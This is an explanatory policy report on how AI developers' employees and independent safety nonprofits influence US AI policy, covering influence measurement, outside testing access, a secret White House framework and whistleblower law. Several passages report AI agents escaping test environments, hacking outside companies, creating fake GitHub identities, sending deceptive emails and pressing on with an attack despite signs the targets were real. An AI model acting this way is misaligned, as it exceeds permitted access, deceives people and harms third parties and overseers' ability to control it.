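# The relative influence of AI developers' staff and independent safety organisations on AI policy

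## Who are the two groups, and how can their influence be measured?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. As their models have grown more powerful, employees of these companies and independent nonprofit organisations have pressed governments, above all that of the United States, to prepare for the dangers. The two groups often want similar things, but they differ in what they know, what they can safely say in public and who listens to them. It is not obvious which group has more effect on policy. Comparing them requires a clear definition of who belongs to each group and a way to tell whether a group helped cause a policy change or only happened to favour it.

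Much of what they ask for concerns speed. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, which may include slowing down but need not mean stopping. In July 2026, employees of several developers asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to help build the tools for pacing, because they wanted the option to slow down later. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

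One possible tool for pacing is a compute limit, which caps the computing power used to train or run AI, usually in arithmetic operations or chips. A treaty might forbid any training run above 10^26 operations, for example. AI could still become more capable under such a cap because developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more out of the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that would have needed eight times the permitted computation at the start. Pacing can also work without a compute limit, for instance by restricting how much of the research into new models AI systems may do themselves.

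### Staff, executives and lobbyists

News reports often speak of "the labs" or "the industry" wanting something, which can refer to staff, executives or lobbyists. Staff are employees who speak or act in a personal capacity, such as an engineer who signs an open letter. Executives are the chief executives, founders and other top managers who can commit the company. Lobbyists, whether employees or outside hires, present the company's position to officials. The distinction between staff and lobbyists depends more on the capacity in which a person acts than on their job title. For example, a member of a developer's policy team acts as a lobbyist when meeting a senator on the company's behalf, but as staff when signing a letter in a personal capacity.

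The gap between staff and executives is also legal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes a structure where an entity made up of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of share that carries a vote "only on certain limited matters", so if they disagreed with the founders about a bill, they could not use those shares to decide Anthropic's position.

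Unlike most staff activity, lobbying leaves a public record of spending because US law requires disclosure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Nick Schwellenbach's review of these disclosures for the nonprofit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies do not all lobby for the same thing, and some favour more oversight. But the spending promotes each company's position, whether or not its engineers agree.

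The July statement shows that staff and executives can be hard to separate. Its heading attributes it to 1,171 "employees of frontier AI companies", including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Twelve of the first twenty signers listed are chief executives, chief scientists, other chief officers, vice-presidents or co-founders. A note marks the signers' comments as personal but does not mention their signatures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

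A chief executive's signature matters even when a thousand other people sign, partly because a chief executive can start doing what the letter discusses, so officials will read the signature as a hint of company policy. It also affects how much evidence the other signatures provide, because an employee who signs alongside the boss runs less risk than one who signs against the boss, and a few may sign to please. If a company helped to write the text, the text probably leaves out anything the company would not accept. This doesn't make the staff insincere, but if the US government acts on the statement, nobody can simply credit the staff.

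Independent action by staff is easier to see when they and their managers seem to want different things. For example, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes employees urging limits on military uses of AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take up a Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

### Independent safety organisations

An independent safety organisation is a nonprofit outside the developers that works to reduce risks from advanced AI. These organisations do four main kinds of work, and many do more than one.

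Advocacy groups try to persuade officials or the public directly. The AI Policy Network does so in Washington, and the Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, is a watchdog for the companies' conduct. Policy research organisations, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyse proposals and write their own. Among the testers, METR measures what new models can do, often with access that the developers grant. This access gives METR knowledge that other outsiders lack, but makes its work partly dependent on the companies' goodwill. Protest groups, of which PauseAI is the most visible, hold demonstrations and call for an international halt.

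These organisations are small, and few publish regular headcounts, so their sizes are only approximate. In 2025 METR and the two research organisations each had dozens of staff at most, the Midas Project had a handful, and PauseAI relied on a small paid staff and many volunteers. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to the account of its filing in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fifty nonprofits of forty people each would employ well under half as many. But headcount overstates the staff's advantage, because most of those 5,300 people do not work on policy, and those who take it up in a personal capacity must fit it around a demanding job, while many nonprofit employees work on policy as their job.

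People also move between the two groups. Developers hire from the nonprofits, and former employees join or found nonprofits, so a person's group depends on where they worked when they acted. A researcher who testifies a few days after resigning no longer counts as staff, even though everything in the testimony may come from inside the company.

### What counts as influence

Political scientists usually start by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the classic 1957 version, Robert Dahl defined one actor's power over another as the extent to which it gets the other to do something the other would not otherwise have done. Similarly, policy influence is a change in what a government considers, decides or carries out that would not have happened without the actor. A group that campaigned for a law that would have passed anyway was lucky rather than influential, though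 it may never know this.

Persuading a legislator to vote yes is only one form of influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) lists fifteen mechanisms through which industry affects policy, from private meetings to shared social circles. Four broad kinds of influence matter most for comparing developers' staff with nonprofits.

Setting the agenda comes earliest. Whoever persuades officials to treat automated AI research as a problem, or as less urgent than competition with China, shapes later choices without working on a bill. Shaping a text is narrower and easier to document, because the wording changes. For example, a definition may be revised, a threshold raised, or "must" replaced with "may". Opponents can also block a measure, either openly at a vote or through procedure. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that joins a technical standards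 committee and repeatedly stalls its discussions. The most effective blocking may leave no trace, since a legislator who expects a fight may never introduce the bill. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point in 1962 against colleagues who studied only visible government decisions.

The last kind of influence is supplying information. Companies start with an advantage because they know things about their models that officials do not, and they can choose what to release. A nonprofit's test results or an employee's testimony can reduce that advantage.

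Wei and colleagues developed their list of mechanisms to study regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces a policy outcome against the public interest. They stress that much industry influence is not capture, and that regulators need industry's expertise. Most of the mechanisms apply equally well to staff and nonprofits. Calling an outcome capture, however, depends on a judgement about what the public interest required. Influence can be identified without that judgement, since a group can have a great deal of it and do harm.

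### Three ways of measuring it

Andreas Dür, who studies interest groups in the European Union, set out the three usual methods in a 2008 note on methodology.

Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step. The researcher collects drafts, finds the day a clause changed and asks whom the drafter had met that week. At best, this turns up a sentence in a law that matches one in somebody's memo. But most conversations between officials and outsiders leave no public record, and even OpenAI's role in the July statement became news through a remark Altman made to reporters. The method is also more likely to detect the influence of a nonprofit that publishes its proposals than that of an engineer, who may just ring a friend in government.

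A second approach scores each group by how much of what it said it wanted appears in the outcome. This requires no access to private meetings and can be applied to many bills at once. But the score does not separate influence from luck, and groups often ask for more than they expect to get. It can also credit groups that did nothing. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts AI politics in the United States into six factions, including AI Safety and two kinds of populists. If three factions want the same restriction and it passes, all three score a success, even if only one of them worked for it.

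Researchers can also ask insiders who influenced policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how industry influences AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy aimed at legislators, 10 named influence through academics and 9 named control over information. People close to events notice things that no document records. But these figures show how many experts named each mechanism, not how much it changed policy. And because the question was about "industry", the answers don't distinguish a company's staff from its executives.

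Insiders also have a stake in the answer. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Gage reports $44.4 million in 2026 election spending by safety-minded and populist super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates), against $27.9 million by their pro-industry rivals. Steinhauser was therefore wrong to say "all", though he also had company lobbying in mind, and super PACs are only one channel.

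The most fundamental problem with every method is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the actor. For example, on 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The staff statement appeared a week later, by which time, as Nolan notes, the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting the release of frontier models. If the government had then announced a programme on pacing, the cause could plausibly have been the staff, Anthropic's executives or the hacking incident.

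Researchers try to measure influence by comparing similar bills in states where a group was and was not active, or an official's position before and after a meeting. These comparisons are useful only to the extent that the cases are otherwise alike. In AI policy they rarely are, because there are few bills to compare and new events change the debate every month.

### An invented bill

Suppose a state bill would require AI developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly independent audit. A year ago the companies' executives opposed the whole bill. Now they accept the first two requirements and ask the committee to drop the audit. Three hundred staff sign a letter asking to keep all three, and two nonprofits ask for the same. The committee deletes the audit clause and the rest becomes law.

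| Method | Executives | Staff | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against this year's requests | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Score, using the executives' position of a year ago | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tracing the drafts | Sent the amendment that deleted the audit | No wording found | Wrote the text of the incident clause |
| Asking ten participants who mattered most | Named by 7 | Named by 1 | Named by 2 |

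The executives won outright if the law is compared with what they requested this year, but they did worse than their opponents if it is compared with their position a year ago. Which comparison is right depends on whether the earlier position was sincere or a bargaining stance, which only the executives know.

The researcher finds that the committee's chair had decided to drop the audit before the company's executives supplied the wording. In an older memo, the state's finance office warned that the state had too few qualified auditors, and the chair wrote "drop this" in the margin a week before the company lobbyist's email arrived. The drafts alone seem to show that the company was responsible, since its lobbyist sent the amendment four days before the vote. The interviews don't correct this impression, because most of the participants saw the lobbyist and never saw the memo.

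Suppose the year could be rerun with one actor missing, which is impossible in real life. The audit clause would still be dropped without the executives' request, but without the staff letter the chair would never schedule a hearing and no law would pass. By the definition of policy influence, the staff therefore had more than anyone else, even though only one participant in ten named them and they lost the only dispute that made the news.

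The scores also can't separate the influence of staff from that of nonprofits, because both groups asked for the same thing and so get the same score whatever each contributed. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a case in which their requests differed, or a contribution that only one group could have made. For example, if the incident clause covered a kind of accident that no company had disclosed, someone inside a company had probably described it to whoever drafted the clause.

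## Who knows what happens inside the AI companies?

Employees of a frontier developer can describe undisclosed accidents because they work with a model long before anybody else sees it. The people who plan a training run know what they want from the model and how much computing power the run will take. Researchers test unfinished versions, and other employees start using the model in their own work, including developing its successor. Customers, journalists and most officials first see it on release day, along with whatever the company chooses to publish about it.

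A pilot study in early 2026 gives an idea of what outsiders normally lack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving. An engineer at one of these companies may know much of this about their own employer but usually knows little about the other three, so METR's evaluators could make comparisons that such an engineer usually could not.

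Even a company's own staff can miss incidents. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems during a cybersecurity exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such cases and reported three, but the search missed a batch. Its researchers discovered the January incident in August, when they came across the missing batch while assembling material for an outside review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for seven months, apparently unnoticed. Staff could search those files whenever they had a reason to, and the outside review gave them a reason in this case.

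Someone also has to interpret the files. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said those claims had been too strong. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from points partway through its attack and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing its task. An official who read the July account could not have run that experiment, because it requires the model, the transcript and people who know how to use both.

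### Expertise as a subsidy

Most legislators have nobody to run such experiments for them, and they have dozens of other subjects to deal with. In 2006, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff based a theory of lobbying on this shortage of staff and time. Earlier theories mostly treated lobbying as a way to trade donations for votes or to change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff treated it as a subsidy, in which lobbyists pick legislators who already share their goal and give them policy information, political intelligence (such as who is likely to vote which way) and labour.

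Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month for AI and housing, and an amendment on either subject takes 10 hours. An office that divides its time equally writes five of each. If an outside expert does half the work on every AI amendment, each one takes the office only 5 hours, and the same division of time yields ten amendments on AI and still five on housing. The senator does twice as much about AI without changing any opinion. Hall and Deardorff compared this to a matching grant, because the help is useful only if the office puts in hours of its own.

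The theory implies that the most useful helper supplies what the office most lacks. Nonprofits with full-time policy teams can provide labour and political intelligence. Developers' staff, acting in their spare time, have few hours to give but may know facts that nobody else can offer. Company lobbyists can provide all three, and there are many of them. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023.

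A subsidy of expertise can also steer policy. A senator and a company may both sincerely want AI to be safe, while the company would rather avoid an outside audit. Its experts can explain in detail how an incident-reporting rule would work and leave the senator's office to work out the audit on its own. Reporting then becomes easier to legislate than auditing, although nobody has told the senator anything false. An office with a second source of expertise is harder to steer in this way.

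Hall and Deardorff's theory gives persuasion a smaller role than some rival theories do. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in the 1990s that groups lobby legislators who might vote against them, and lobby their allies largely to counteract the other side's lobbying. This disagreement matters for AI because an engineer who reveals an unknown accident may persuade a legislator who would never have accepted help with drafting.

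### Who supplies evidence?

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. About half named control over information as a way companies influence policy, and many more named agenda-setting. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The interviewer gave the experts a table of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. Only two interviewees, a current and a former congressional staffer, came from government. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the findings don't show what an engineer acting alone might pass on to a congressional aide. They also describe early 2024, before most of the bills and incidents that now dominate the debate.

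Public comments show more directly who supplies information. When a US federal agency plans a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what evidence people put into comments on AI.

The researchers began with 208 notices in the government's official journal and kept 40 that strongly concerned AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These 40 had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to find the citations and checked its output against a set they had labelled by hand. They then compared how many sources each type of commenter cited at the same comment length, allowing for differences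 between topics and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate.

| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
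| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*\* Too uncertain to distinguish from the business rate.*

Businesses mainly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited far more law, and Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work between them. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Civil society organisations were the largest group among those 38, with 13.

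Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. This seems right. They also call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen an official's choices. That is harder to accept, because they did not record what each comment asked for, and a nonprofit can cite forty sources that all support the same policy.

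Counting citations also misses the information that matters most here, because a developer that describes its own unpublished experience adds nothing to its score, however useful the description. Much of what developers do publish about their models appears on their own websites, which the study puts in the same category as news articles and social media posts. Its "business" category includes every kind of firm, and an engineer writing in a personal capacity would probably count as an individual. The study does suggest that nonprofits have plenty of published evidence, but they lack the information that companies haven't published.

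Supplying evidence also does not guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure what regulators did with the citations. They cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect a rule from challenge in court.

### The framework that outsiders could not read

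Public comment is possible only when the government publishes its plans, and in 2026 the White House wrote an important AI policy without doing so. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was to set confidentiality and security rules for that access and determine which "trusted partners" would also see models early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

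The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its AI framework. The next day several large technology companies went to Washington to review the text, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the government had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. There were some grounds for secrecy, since the order classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model falls under the framework, but it did not classify the framework as a whole.

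This gave companies an advantage over nonprofits, but their staff did not necessarily share it. The people who commented on the draft did so on their employers' behalf, so this report counts them as lobbyists. A researcher at one of those companies who wanted to criticise the framework in a personal capacity may have known no more about it than a newspaper reader.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the White House AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes an alliance that ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen. The nonprofits Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led it. Most of the signatories were general civic, consumer or policy groups, so the letter is evidence of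 wider demand than the safety organisations could have produced alone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for publication of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, while accepting that some parts might have to stay secret. It argued that withholding these details would put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress could not sensibly write its own rules without knowing what the administration had already arranged. In terms of the subsidy theory, the secrecy left one side unable to help legislators with the most relevant text in the field.

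Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government's grounds for withholding it included the exemption for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that even unclassified material need not go to everyone.

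By the end of October, neither the letter nor the lawsuit had led to the release of a single page. The secrecy also left foreign governments uncertain. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other countries.

### Outside testers and the people who let them in

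Some outside organisations do get access to AI companies. METR is the main example among nonprofits, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department, do similar work. All three make officials less dependent on what companies tell them, but they need the companies to grant that access.

METR tries to protect its judgement in several ways. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. It also evaluates some models after release without the developer's involvement. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR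 tries to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers at least know which ones they must take on trust.

The companies kept some control over the early-2026 pilot. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's own description, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. A company could therefore keep the reassuring evidence and remove the rest. METR might refuse to publish on such terms, but it would then risk losing access to the next model.

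The UK's AI Security Institute has public money and a longer record. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff includes former employees of OpenAI and Google. In August 2026 the institute was the first to report that models had created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails during its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms.

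The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations as voluntary. A month later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a *Financial Times* report that this was the first release of a major model to bypass the institute in this way, and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not check whether it had played any part.

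One refusal may not amount to a policy. Only days earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a British government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Refusing also attracts bad publicity. This refusal made the news within days, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a worrying precedent. Still, the threat of bad publicity is a weak guarantee of access, especially if officials in Washington would prefer the company to refuse. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

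Mandatory testing would stop companies from refusing tests, but it would give more power to governments, which can also shut testers out or keep them quiet. The US centre's recent history gives reason for concern. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described giving the centre access to the company's systems at several stages of development. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position has become less secure. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs.

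In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the centre would then learn more about the companies' models while sharing less of its knowledge with the public.

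Testers have independent access to the extent that they can choose what to examine, publish what they find and return for the next model without needing anyone's goodwill. None of the three bodies meets that standard. METR and the UK institute depend on the companies' consent, and the US centre depends on both the companies and the White House, which can decide what it publishes. For now, the best protection is probably to have several testers who answer to different people, because one may be able to publish a finding that another has to suppress.

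Anthropic's agreement with METR on the hacking incidents goes further than the usual arrangement. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's employees, whom the company has permitted to share confidential information. Employees can therefore tell an outside investigator what they know without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The initial term is eight weeks. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

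## Who is free to speak, and who is believed?

Anthropic's employees can speak openly to METR because Anthropic has allowed it. A researcher who talks to an outside safety organisation without permission may lose their job. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that the public did not know exactly what the three had shared or with whom. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact when METR investigated how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

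The three denied mishandling anything. In an open letter on 8 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they warned that statements about the case had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the information at issue. Engineers deciding whether to contact METR can't see it either, so the firings may frighten them whoever is right.

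### What keeps staff quiet

Two kinds of contract term directly restrict what staff can say. Confidentiality clauses forbid them to share the company's private information, whether or not it is embarrassing, while non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, even if it relies only on public facts. Confidentiality has a legitimate use, since it can keep training methods from competitors and stop criminals from learning how a developer's models break into networks, but it is harder to think of a safety reason for banning criticism.

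Google DeepMind's contracts long contained a non-disparagement clause that continued to apply after people left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause. One of them thought that if it was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. But most criticism of an employer isn't a protected disclosure, and few engineers could say which criticism is.

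In November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticise the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left over Google's military work and spoke publicly before the company made that promise. She said she had always been ready to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different". The promise does not help current staff, and it is weaker than deleting the clause.

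Pay can keep staff quiet even without a contract clause. Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Someone who leaves one year into a four-year, $2 million grant keeps $500,000 and gives up the rest. Immigration law adds to the pressure on foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual US work visa for skilled employees, has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

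These pressures are weakest for the most sought-after researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small elite whose skills are so scarce that they can dispute company strategy on social media and keep their jobs. A junior engineer on a visa can't count on the same tolerance. The staff who speak publicly are therefore probably unrepresentative, since a disproportionate share of them could quickly find another job.

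Even a researcher with nothing to fear financially may keep quiet to stay influential. Colleagues might stop inviting a public critic to the meetings where they decide what to release. Since a researcher can usually break with colleagues publicly only once, it seems sensible to wait for a more serious problem, and the same reasoning will apply again next year. Outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet researcher is waiting or is satisfied.

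Staff may also come to see things as their employer does. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argued that spending long hours among people paid by the same company damages a researcher's judgement about safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which advertises jobs at developers, replied that working there can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that worried employees also change what their colleagues believe. None of them had data on this.

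In an experiment unrelated to AI, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and asked each student to predict what a judge would award. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the driver. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was only about $6,900. Having a side, even for less than an hour, changed how they read the evidence. Staff at nonprofits also have a side, so the experiment is a reason to discount somewhat what both groups say.

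### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had put employees' vested shares at risk. These ought to be safe, because employees have already earned them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have meant losing nearly $2 million in vested equity.

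The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, though Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Press coverage brought about these changes in about a week, without action by a court or regulator.

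On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that insiders were "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public" (quoted in South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Only seven gave their names, and just one of those seven still worked at a developer. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

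The letter rested on a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what the signatories feared was legal. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

- not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
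- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. It would leave an employee to judge when the other routes had failed, and a company might reasonably worry about what a mistaken employee would publish.

### What the law protects now

California has gone some way towards the anonymous channel with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that covers the developers of the most powerful models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, which now includes hiding a critical safety incident or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger when nobody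 has broken a law.

| Whom the employee tells | Any employee, about a breach of law | Covered employee, about a catastrophic risk with no breach |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protected | Protected |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protected | Not protected |
| A journalist or an outside nonprofit | Not protected | Not protected |

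A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This part of the law would not protect an engineer who foresees 40 deaths. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which can cover serious danger to one person.

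Nobody yet knows how many employees the law covers, and courts may have to decide. It excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

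California's AI law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates and tell their directors about reports every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that developers do not have to tell a director or officer whom the report accuses. A company may still be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, because few people know about any given problem.

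The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, partly because SB 53 can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Without such a rule, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies.

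These legal protections probably don't cover the three researchers fired in October. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point, since a general right to give company files to any nonprofit would make it hard to keep dangerous models secure. Without such protection, though, the law helps staff inform officials but not the nonprofits that advise those officials.

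No federal law was written specifically for AI employees. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it threatens fewer than 50 people. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter. The bill was still in committee a year after its introduction.

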